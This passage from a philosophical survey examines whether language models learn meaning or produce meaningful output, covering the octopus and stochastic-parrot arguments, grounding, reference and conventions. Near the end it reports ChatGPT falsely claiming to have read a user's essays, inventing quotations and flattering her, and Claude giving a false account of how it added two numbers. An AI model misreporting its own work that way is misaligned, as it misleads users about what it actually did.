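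Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière restate the difficulty for neural networks as the vector grounding problem. An embedding is richer than a dictionary entry because it encodes how similar a word is to others. For example, the vector for "coconut" may lie close to the one for "mango". But that closeness is a relation between the two words and doesn't connect either of them to an actual fruit.

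Bender and Koller add two narrower thought experiments. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and must then execute a program. A Java program's meaning is easy to define as the function from its inputs to its outputs, but the code alone does not include those inputs and outputs. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must then say how many of the dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous because the training data lack what the tests require.

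They also appeal to research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when the speaker was in the room but not when the speaker was on a screen. This is good evidence that people learn language through interaction, but weaker evidence about what is possible for a system that learns differently and from vastly more text.

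### Stochastic parrots

A year later the argument reappeared in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which was chiefly about the risks of building ever larger language models. These included environmental harm and the difficulty of knowing what is in huge collections of web text, which overrepresent dominant viewpoints. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical essay, quotes in full the sentence that the title phrase comes from. That sentence describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it observed in its training data, according to probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

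The paper also says that no intention to communicate lies behind the text a language model generates, and that the text rests on neither a model of the world nor a model of what the reader is thinking. Its reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot share thoughts.

These are separate claims, and the one about a model of the world is the easiest to test. Othello-GPT's record of the board is evidence that predicting strings can produce such a model, at least in the minimal sense. In a line-by-line reading of the passage, Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who is sympathetic to the paper, finds the claim about the reader the hardest to accept, because a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. Salvaggio also notes that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with others, and compares a model that learns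 from this data to a dog that goes to church without being Catholic, because the data preserve the surface of that activity but not the intent behind it.

Bender returned to the phrase in 2026 in "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", as did Margaret Mitchell, one of her three co-authors on the paper, in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*. Mitchell says the phrase names a mistake in reasoning. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so when language models produce fluent language, people conclude that the models are intelligent.

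That is a mistake, as ELIZA showed in the 1960s. But saying so is a much narrower claim than the 2021 argument, and a person can accept it while crediting a model with intelligence on other grounds, such as new proofs. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* objects that exposing the mistake was a goal of the 2021 argument, not one of its implications. It adds that the further claim, that models lack the internal operations that constitute reasoning, must be judged separately.

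Some people in the AI industry have answered that humans are stochastic parrots too. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender replies that we do reuse other people's phrases, but we do so because they mean something to us and we intend to communicate something with them. This reply restates the 2020 definition, so it will convince only those who already accept that definition.

### Meaning as a role in inference

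In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenged the argument by rejecting its definition of meaning. They appealed instead to conceptual role, a word's connections to other words and concepts. They point out that many meaningful words refer to nothing we can find in the world. "Therefore" and "perhaps" are examples, and even "postage" is hard to explain without mentioning letters, payment and delivery. If meaning consists of such connections, a system can learn it from text, because text contains many of them.

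Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls this inferential semantics and thinks it odd to deny that language models have it, because they recognise synonyms, complete analogies and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Anyone who denies it must claim that the models memorised all these inferences, but the models are too small to store most of their training text and can handle sentences they have never seen.

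Conceptual role has trouble explaining truth, however. Suppose that all glorps are blivets and that Sam is a glorp. Anyone can infer that Sam is a blivet, and could even learn a whole book about glorps, without being able to tell whether any sentence in it is true. The inferences determine which sentences follow from which, but not what the world would have to be like for any of them to be true. Most theories of meaning hold that a sentence's meaning must determine at least that.

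Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model's representations could carry something like sense even if they lack reference.

This reply fails if we grant Bender and Koller their definition of meaning. They concede that a system could perhaps learn elaborate structures of relations between words from form alone, but they decline to call those structures meaning. For this reason, Søgaard suspects that people who say models have only syntax and people who say models have inferential semantics largely agree about the models.

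### What text reveals about its writers

Other critics accept the definition but dispute the third step of the argument. We often learn about hidden things from their effects, as a doctor learns about a disease from its symptoms. Writers' intentions partly cause what they write. If "Open the window!" is followed by "Thanks, it was stuffy in here", the second sentence is evidence of what the first speaker wanted. A model that represents what writers are trying to do will predict their next words better, so training on prediction favours such a model.

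Bender and Koller partly accept this. They say that whatever the octopus learns reflects what A and B intend, but that it is hopeless to reconstruct those intentions without some way to form and test hypotheses about them. But prediction provides a kind of test, because a wrong guess about the writer's purpose tends to produce a wrong guess about the next sentence. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication and a desire to take part in it. The paper also asks whether there is any limit, knowable in advance, to what language can teach.

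Mathematical results on this question are mixed. Bender and Koller concede that a learner equipped to interpret the unit tests in GitHub code, which specify what a program should return for a given input, would have partial grounding. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), by William Merrill and colleagues, studies a general version of this. Its learner can check assertions that two expressions have the same value, such as "2 + 3 equals 5". If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent. But if an expression's value can vary with context, as the value of x does in a program, then for some languages no algorithm can do this.

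Ordinary prose contains subtler clues. After writing "I have two dogs", a writer has little reason to add "I have a dog", because the first sentence entails the second. Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved in 2022 that if writers always avoided redundancy in this way, one could tell from a perfect language model's probabilities which sentences entail which. Later experiments on real models detected entailment well above chance, but only with the test reversed, apparently because real writers repeat and explain themselves more than the theory assumed. Even a perfect result would show only how sentences relate to each other, not what they are about.

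Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, set a limit on recovering intentions themselves. They measure how uncertain a listener remains about the intended meaning after reading an utterance, and split this uncertainty into two parts:

H(meaning | words) = H(meaning | words, context) + I(meaning; context | words)

The first part is doubt that would remain even for a listener who shared the speaker's situation. The second is what the situation would add to the words. When a builder shouts "Slab!", for instance, the word doesn't say whether he wants a slab or is warning someone about one, but the building site usually makes it clear. If there are n possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one satisfies

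p ≤ 1 − [H(meaning | words) − H₂(p)] / log₂(n − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p. Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns. Suppose that five pronouns would fit a certain gap and that the words leave 1 bit of uncertainty about which the speaker had in mind. The formula then caps success at about 83%, however much text a system has read.

The cap applies equally to a person who reads the same words without knowing the situation. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as context, and a language model normally has that in its prompt. When the words leave little doubt about what is meant, the cap is close to 100%. The theorem assumes the best possible method of decoding and doesn't address how anyone could find that method from text. The octopus's difficulty was finding it, so the theorem does little to support or undermine Bender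 and Koller's third step.

### Dictionaries without parallel text

Translation offers more direct evidence about what text contains. Translation programs normally learn from texts that exist in both languages, but researchers have also extracted bilingual dictionaries from separate collections of text in each language, with no translated sentences.

The method uses distances between word embeddings. Suppose that in an English model "dog" and "cat" are 1.0 apart, "dog" and "car" 5.0, and "cat" and "car" 6.0. A German model has three unknown words, with 0.9 between X and Z, 5.1 between X and Y, and 6.2 between Y and Z. The closest pair must be "dog" and "cat", so Y ("Auto") is "car". Since Y is farther from Z than from X, Z ("Katze") is "cat" and X ("Hund") is "dog". These numbers are invented, but real methods use the same kind of match across thousands of words. Only the pattern of relations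 between vectors has to be similar in the two languages, so a word's vector need not resemble that of its translation.

The same approach can connect words to pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) answers the octopus argument with evidence that a language model's word embeddings can be mapped onto a vision model's embeddings accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts. Søgaard cites similar matches with knowledge databases and recordings of brain activity. Some of these methods need a few known pairs, while others need none.

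Søgaard argues that if language models had learned only syntax or inferential roles, nobody could extract dictionaries from them in this way. That premise is doubtful because English and German speakers draw similar inferences about dogs and cars, so two networks made up only of inferences could have matching shapes even if neither referred to anything. Bender and Koller had already written that accurate translation learned from separate texts would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested it might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding.

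The match between words and pictures is harder for them to dismiss because it bears directly on their thought experiment about unconnected text and photographs. They assumed that nothing in such data could link the word "dog" to the dogs in the pictures. But if the word and picture embeddings have similar enough shapes, matching those shapes would link the word to the pictures. This could fail where the pattern is symmetrical. If every other word were as far from "dog" as from "cat", the two could not be told apart by distance.

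So this reply partly holds even under the definition. Text alone can teach a system much of what it needs to connect words to things, but someone still has to supply the pictures and do the matching. Søgaard allows for this by distinguishing weak reference, to some representation of the world, from strong reference, to the world itself. He claims that the evidence supports at least the weak kind. A defender might add that people also know the world only through their representations of it, but those representations come from eyes and hands that the world affects directly, while the octopus receives only the signals sent over the cable.

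### Rewards for accuracy

Mollo and Millière propose that post-training for accuracy gives internal states the function of tracking the world, which would supply the missing connection. On this view, meaning does involve something outside language, but the second step of Bender and Koller's argument fails for assistants because their training includes a signal that depends on more than the form of the answer.

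Søgaard objects that this makes reference depend too much on history. If a base model were already so good that post-training changed nothing, the post-trained model would have exactly the same weights as a copy that skipped post-training. Yet on Mollo and Millière's view, only the post-trained model would refer to Madrid when it produced "Madrid". Companies constantly copy models and train the copies further, so Søgaard thinks the view would lead to absurd results in practice.

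The objection is weaker than it first appears. Differences in history or surroundings sometimes do change what a state stands for, as with the identical cash registers in Madrid and New York. Søgaard accepts something similar for proper names, whose reference he thinks depends more on chains of communication than on anything inside the model. Mollo and Millière could also say that post-training selects the weights even when it leaves them unchanged, much as natural selection preserves an eye that already works well. They would still have to accept that the copy that skipped post-training lacks the function.

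A more practical problem is that the reward may not track the truth. People who rate answers can be wrong, and a model rewarded for pleasing them may develop states that track what they believe. When a program checks the answer, as in mathematics or code, the reward is tied more closely to the facts but covers a narrower range of subjects.

### When the data include more than text

Bender and Koller wrote that a system could conceivably learn meaning if developers add grounding data to the text, such as photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded, to the extent that the data represent communicative intentions. They also say that their argument does not apply to systems trained on reading-comprehension questions.

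By that standard, the argument does not apply to most current assistants. A captioned photograph pairs a form with something it describes. A person's choice between two answers is evidence about which one met the request, and Cheng and Cotterell treat such feedback as a signal that text collections lack. The Java test was supposed to be impossible without inputs and outputs, but a model gets both if it writes Java during training and is rewarded when the program runs correctly.

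*Polly Wants a Better Argument*, another critical essay, argues that the parrot phrase no longer describes the leading models if it covers only systems trained to predict strings. If it also covers models trained on images and by reinforcement learning, the essay argues, its defenders have gone beyond the premises that supported it. The essay concedes that current models' success with Java might even confirm that meaning requires grounding.

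A model trained on more than text falls outside the argument, but it may still not have learned meaning, because the extra data may cover only part of what people talk about. Photographs, for example, help more with "coconut" than with "mortgage". A caption describes what is in a picture but doesn't always show why the author wrote it, which matters if meaning is a relation between words and intentions.

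Tools complicate the question, because an assistant can check a live timetable to see whether a train has left. Salvaggio doubts that this changes much about meaning, since the train's position reaches the model as more text. But a human dispatcher also learns where the trains are from text on a screen, and we still take the dispatcher's reports to be about trains. Any difference must come from what the dispatcher learned about trains elsewhere. Looking something up while the model is in use doesn't change its weights, so it can't fill a gap in what the model learned. If developers instead train a model to arrange journeys and reward it only when the passenger catches the train, real departures help determine the weights.

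## Do the outputs themselves mean anything?

A photocopier understands nothing, yet a photocopy of a novel is as meaningful as the novel. So even if a language model has never learned what any word means, the sentences it outputs might still mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. They accept that the outputs are fluent and useful, and their argument is short:

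1. What an expression means on a particular occasion depends on the intentions of whoever produces it.
2. Language models do not have intentions of the right kind.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

### Bats, boots and a tall five-year-old

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with an ambiguous word. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She might mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they think that what she has literally said depends on which she had in mind. To show that it doesn't depend on her listeners, they imagine that Sita has mistaken sports equipment for an animal, while everyone else can see what it is. Her listeners naturally think she means the equipment, which would make her remark true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false.

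"Malik is quite tall" raises the same issue without an ambiguous word. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, Sita says this about Malik, a five-year-old she babysits. He is 130 cm tall, well above average for his age. The remark is true if it compares him with other five-year-old boys and false if it compares him with people in general. They think Sita's intention determines which comparison is meant, but that nothing determines it when a model outputs the sentence, unless the user's prompt supplies the comparison. That exception is large, since most of what a chatbot outputs is an answer to something.

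When Sita says "There is something in the boot", "boot" means footwear in Canadian English but can also mean the luggage space of a car in British English. Her intention has to settle which variety of English she is speaking, but she can't intend just anything. In Toronto, she has no reason to expect her listeners to think of a car, so she can't use the sentence to tell them that something is in a car's luggage space.

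Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise from this case to every word. They argue that any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages with different conventions, so even an unambiguous word means something only when a speaker picks out one set of conventions. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, cites a relevant reply by the philosopher Emma Borg. Even if a convention exists only because earlier speakers had certain intentions, it doesn't follow that everyone who later uses the word needs such an intention.

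### Intentions that nobody notices

People seldom plan what their words will mean, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions. Someone who knows both meanings of "bat" has a concept for each. If a belief that contains the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about an animal, even if she couldn't explain this.

They give several reasons why models lack even these. Tokenisers split text by frequency, so tokens often fail to match units of meaning. A transformer performs the same kinds of operation on any data, and cannot distinguish vectors that encode sentences from those that encode amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. Its training rewards correct predictions, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict a token. Finally, a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, so nothing inside it could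 make an output mean one kind rather than the other.

The last reason is mistaken. "Bat" has a single embedding when it enters the network, but the attention steps then change the vector at its position to reflect the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić use "racket" to explain how training separates a word's different uses. The loss falls if the vector for "racket" makes "serve" more likely in a text about tennis and "din" more likely in a text about noise. They cite evidence that language models generally distinguish fine-grained senses this way.

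A model can therefore have internal states that differ between the two meanings of "bat" and help cause its output, which is much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean by an implicit intention. They could still object that these states track patterns in text and have no connection to animals. That objection is the grounding problem, and examples of ambiguity don't strengthen it.

### How meaningless text could inform

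If the outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they seem meaningful and how people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Hilary Putnam in which an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window." English readers will automatically see a sentence, even if they watched the ant make the trail. When pressed, they will agree that the trail itself has no meaning. They were in effect pretending that a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning readers find this way "ersatz meaning".

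The pretence can be worthwhile. Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal or the sports equipment. You choose the animal because that reading answers your question and is more likely to teach you something, while the other makes the sentence obviously false. The same pretence lets them use ChatGPT's figure for the height of five-year-olds without contradicting their view. On that view, a chatbot's output is not testimony, and they leave open what else would justify believing the figure.

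### Borrowed reference

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) also starts with marks in the sand. Ants at a picnic happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" just as your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a one-sentence article he has just read, which wrongly credited Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof. Luke has still said something false about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

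Luke's beliefs can't explain the difference, because the person who fits them is Gödel. On Kripke's account of names, Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because a chain of earlier speakers links it to Peano himself. Putnam made a similar point about ordinary nouns. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

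Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism to answer the objection that a model receives only form. They argue that its training text consists of "forms with particular histories of referential use". These histories can fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to them, just as Luke can refer to Peano without knowing how the name reached him. If so, two models trained on identical text, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, could have the same weights even though their word "water" referred to different liquids.

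Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think the remaining question is whether a model belongs to our speech community as Luke does, and they count its ordinary-looking use of language as some evidence that it does. In *On the Referential Capacity of Language Models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) reject externalism as a general account of reference. A chain of use may explain whom "Peano" refers to, but it can't by itself settle whom "I" refers to, because that changes with the speaker.

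### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

Kripke added a condition that models may not meet. People who pick up a name must intend to use it to refer to the same thing as the person they heard it from. He added this because someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark got the name from earlier speakers, but doesn't use it to refer to the emperor.

Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be minimal. Many speakers couldn't describe it, and it may amount to a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They know of no clear argument that models have or lack it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention of this kind can't resolve ambiguity. Shared names are a hard case for any theory that relies on causal history alone. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the name referred to the person who was its main source in the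 training text, a chatbot that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be referring to a famous boxer.

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model's design can replace the intention Kripke requires. As Millière and Buckner explain his view, the purpose of Kripke's condition was to secure continuity between past and future use, and models can have this continuity without any mental state because developers build them to reproduce patterns of past use. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy "needlessly controversial" and proposes an alternative inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Koch has since defended his own strategy against Green's.

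Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, drops Kripke's condition. Her evidence includes cases where people refer to something involuntarily, and the way children use language. She concludes that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on reference. The aardvark need not be a counterexample, because breaking a chain may take an intention even if continuing it does not. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp adds that what people say gets its meaning both from their beliefs and intentions and from the language they use, whereas she thinks a model's output gets its meaning only from the language.

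Grindrod reaches a similar position through the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished producers from consumers of a name. Producers deal with the named thing directly and can recognise it, while consumers rely on information passed on from producers. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". A language model would be a consumer of every name it uses, so it would depend on people in a way that most people don't depend on each other. Evans also required users of a name to intend to take part in the practice of using it, but Grindrod's version leaves out this requirement. For shared names, Grindrod mentions a proposal that what comes after a word can help determine what it refers to. In the credit score case, the account details that follow the name could determine which Muhammad the message is about.

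### Libraries and photocopiers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that language models are a cultural technology that, like a printing press, passes on what people have already written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this idea under the name "bibliotechnism" and add that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If that is right, the models' outputs can have only derivative meaning, as photocopies do. Suppose a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare because it is causally connected to a name that somebody wrote.

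Unlike a photocopier, though, a language model produces new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald start with n-gram models to explain how these sentences could have derivative meaning. When n is very large, such a model copies long passages. When n is 1, it picks single words at random from its training text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the model happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the whole string would mean nothing, like sand that the wind had blown into the shape of a sentence.

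They then imagine a program that replaces the name in a sentence someone has written. The output might be "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and so must be meaningful, even if nobody has written it before. The words come from human text, and the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure.

A language model doesn't copy sentence structures as directly, so Lederman and Mahowald propose that it preserves intelligibility instead. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language. Good grammar is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. They also require that the output be intelligible because the training text was. As a rough test, they ask whether a model trained on unintelligible text would produce unintelligible output. It presumably would, since a model trained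 to continue shuffled sentences should output shuffled sentences.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If that community's texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would get the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility. But members of that community would use their own conventions to understand both the training text and the outputs. Intelligibility would still carry over from the text to the outputs, as Lederman and Mahowald's view requires.

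### Names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald think that names a model invents are a more serious problem for bibliotechnism. In one of their examples, GPT-4 had to rename a real historical figure and describe the person. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was a member of the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and died in the reaction that followed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training text if nobody there had used it for him. They call this the novel reference problem. It also arises when models name parts of a picture they have just made out of keyboard characters.

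The problem would disappear if GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre, and interpretationism allows for that. On this view, which is close to Dennett's, a model has an intention if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. The model need not be conscious or have a particular internal state corresponding to the intention. Pepp suggests a less demanding solution, which Millière and Buckner describe as relying on a capacity, more basic than language, to have a particular object in mind. A model might exercise this capacity as it processes its input and its own text.

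Stone and Stojnić hold that even people don't need the intention. Suppose a human friend plays the same game and writes the same description of Marion Starlight, but was trying to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and misremembered the facts. Stone and Stojnić judge that the text is still about Robespierre. On this view, a description can give a new name its reference, much as "Jack the Ripper" refers to whoever committed certain murders. This judgement is less secure than the one about Luke, because the name he used, "Peano", already had a history. Someone who gives more weight to intentions could say that the friend has given Barras a new name and a false biography.

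### Meaning by convention

Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots may lack communicative intentions but reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise. On their view, an output has its ordinary meaning if it consists of real words of a language with the right causal history, and if the conventions for combining and interpreting those words apply. They think the same is true of what people say, and offer slips of the tongue as evidence. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point because her answer is false. To be false it must have a meaning, which comes from the word she produced and not the one she intended.

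Stone and Stojnić use lexical selection to explain what makes a sound or mark one word rather than another. This is the stage of speech production at which one entry in the speaker's mental vocabulary becomes more active than the others and controls what comes next. In a slip of the tongue, the speaker selects a neighbouring entry. Spelling isn't enough to identify a word, because "racket" is two words, one for a noise and one for a piece of sports equipment. An entry belongs to a particular word if a history of use connects it to the occasion when somebody coined that word. They argue that language models also acquire entries from human text and select among them, unlike a wave that leaves letters in the sand.

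On this theory, Sita's remark about the bat is false because she selected the word for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's theory also implies that it is false, so her case can't show that intention rather than selection determines what she said. The quiz can distinguish the two because the contestant intends one word and selects another, and the verdict there supports selection.

Pronouns are harder, because "she" can refer to almost any woman or girl. Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules settle this too. One of their examples, from the linguist Andrew Kehler, is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even though Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and the sensible choice. According to Stone and Stojnić, when two clauses are parallel like this, a rule of English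 requires an unstressed object pronoun in the second to refer to the object of the first. The speaker can't change this by intending Thatcher, or even by explaining afterwards that they meant her.

Such rules don't remove every ambiguity. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz is punishing the tickler, and Stanley if she is joining in. The rules determine who "him" is once we know how the clauses are connected, but the sentence allows both connections. Stone and Stojnić treat these as two different underlying forms of the sentence. Someone who thinks meaning depends on intentions can still ask what makes a chatbot's output an instance of one form and not the other. Perhaps the network selects a connection as it selects a word, but Stone and Stojnić's evidence about models mostly concerns words.

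They also have to explain how conventions can apply to a system that doesn't take part in them, since on standard accounts people follow a convention by coordinating their intentions. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program. The program's outputs count as chess moves because its designers made it conform to the rules, even though it doesn't intend to follow them.

### Hallucination and flattery

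Stone and Stojnić think that criticism of chatbots depends on their outputs being meaningful. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised one as "a stunning piece", though it had not retrieved the essay. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered "I am actually reading them—every word" and then quoted lines she had never written.

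People call invented quotations like these hallucinations. Stone and Stojnić argue that this complaint makes sense only if the output describes Guinzburg's essays and gets them wrong. Complaints about flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, also depend on meaning, because we have to know what an output means to tell whether it panders to a user's beliefs. Critics who deny that outputs mean anything have to use clumsy descriptions, such as saying that ChatGPT produced text that readers tend to interpret as false.

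Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept such descriptions. They define hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation, and a sentence needs only ersatz meaning to be false in that sense. So hallucinations don't prove that outputs have a meaning of their own. Stone and Stojnić give a better argument with their example of a nurse who acted on a message meant for a doctor's child. Few would say that the message was meaningless. Anyone who claims that a chatbot's output needs a matching intention to be meaningful has to explain why human messages can be meaningful without one.

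Stone and Stojnić also imagine that a crowd of very fast human writers had composed the replies to Guinzburg, or that a simple program had stitched them together from passages people had written. She would have read the same words and had the same complaints. On an intention-based theory, the words might have been meaningful in one case and meaningless in another, though she could not have told the difference. Stone and Stojnić assign them the same meaning in every case. They would object to the flattery even if it were true, because it encourages people to overestimate the product and use it compulsively.

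### Which internal facts would matter

Søgaard classifies theories by whether they attribute inferential semantics, reference, or both to language models, and by how they explain where the reference comes from. He finds five positions in the literature and defends a sixth. He also proposes tests for choosing between some of these positions. The last column of the table extends the tests to what researchers might find inside a model.

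| Position | Defended by | Internal facts that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Syntax only | Searle; Bender and Koller | For Searle, none. By Søgaard's test, a world model would refute the position. |
| 2. Inferential semantics without reference | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy | A structure that matches images or other records of the world, and that explains the model's success |
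| 3. Reference through internal structure | Søgaard in earlier work | The absence of such a structure, or evidence that the model doesn't use it |
| 4. Reference through chains of use | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch; Lederman and Mahowald | Few or none, because the history of the words decides |
| 5. Reference for chatbots only, through human feedback | Mollo and Millière | Evidence that feedback did not select any state for tracking the world. The weights alone can't show this. |
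| 6. Reference through both internal structure and chains of use | Søgaard | It depends on the word. Internal structure matters more for colours than for people's names. |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is closest to the first position, and Stone and Stojnić's is closest to the fourth. But Søgaard assumes that producing meaningful text and understanding it take the same abilities, which Stone and Stojnić deny. This disagreement matters for his main objection to the fourth position, that it is too permissive. Suppose two models complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has linked doors with slamming and the other because it has linked them with Benny. A theory based only on chains of use gives no reason to think that the first model understands "door" better. This is a fair objection to a theory of understanding, but it is weaker against Mandelkern and Linzen, who ask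 only whether the word refers, because "door" could mean door in both outputs.

If only chains of use matter, the mechanism that produces a model's words is irrelevant to what they refer to. Related theories require only a little of the mechanism. For Stone and Stojnić, it must select words, and for Lederman and Mahowald, it must preserve intelligibility. Grindrod uses a theory by the philosopher Ruth Millikan to distinguish large language models from bigram models. On this theory, a word is meaningful on a given occasion if the purpose that keeps it in use helps explain why it appears there. Grindrod thinks a large model meets this condition because it has analysed enough of what leads people to use a word, whereas a bigram model has not.

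On a theory that requires intentions for meaning, the mechanism matters as evidence of whether the model has any. Activation patching could test part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case. A researcher would find activations that differ between the animal and the cricket bat, swap them while the model is writing about a bat in a window, and see whether the text changes topic from caves to cricket. If it did, the model would have a state that distinguishes the two meanings and controls what it writes next, which would contradict one of their reasons for denying that it has implicit intentions. They could still deny that the state is about animals. Stone and Stojnić need only evidence that the network selected one of the two words spelled "bat" and not the other.

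## What models say about their own workings

Chatbots often produce sentences about themselves, and researchers can sometimes check these against the system that produced them. In Amanda Guinzburg's conversation, ChatGPT eventually answered that it had failed to mention Madonna or Instagram because it couldn't retrieve the essay that discusses them. Stone and Stojnić would take this answer in its ordinary sense, as a claim about what caused the omission. The claim may be true, since a system that never retrieved an essay has nothing to quote from it. But the same answer falsely implied that ChatGPT had read her essays on another site, so even if the explanation was correct, it's doubtful that ChatGPT gave it for that reason.

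A stated reason is faithful if it matches what caused the answer. Guinzburg could not check this from the conversation, but researchers have come close to checking it for a simple sum.

### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They traced the features that contributed to the answer and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path determines the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 together make an answer ending in 5 more likely. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

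The path for the last digit works like a memorised addition table, and Claude also uses it outside arithmetic. For example, it helps Claude predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the path controls the last digit, although the researchers describe their diagrams of the circuit as simplified.

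When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The traced computation has no carrying step and uses an estimate of the sum's size instead. Claude's explanation is therefore a clear but false account of how the network arrived at 95.

Other models add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix with a clock algorithm, like the one in the small network that adds on a circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that also works on circular representations. All these models presumably learned from many human accounts of carrying, so they might all describe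 the schoolbook method if asked, and their answers would not be evidence of how each one adds.

### Where the explanation comes from

Claude learned to add and to explain addition from different parts of its training text. Predicting the number after "36 + 59 =" requires some procedure that gives 95, and training keeps whatever procedure lowers the loss. The text after "How did you get that?" is usually a person saying they carried the one, so the network learns to predict that. Pretraining never compares this explanation with the activations that produced the sum. People who rate answers in post-training can't make that comparison either, and most would probably approve of the schoolbook explanation. Claude therefore learns to describe how people add, whether or not its own network adds that way.

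People also give false explanations of their own behaviour without meaning to deceive anyone, which psychologists call confabulation. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

The comparison with people is limited. People are often wrong about influences they never noticed, but when they say they carried a one, they usually did, because they learned the procedure as a series of steps and kept track of each step. Even a ten-year-old can report a step of this kind, and Claude's explanation got it wrong.

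### Reasons and mechanisms

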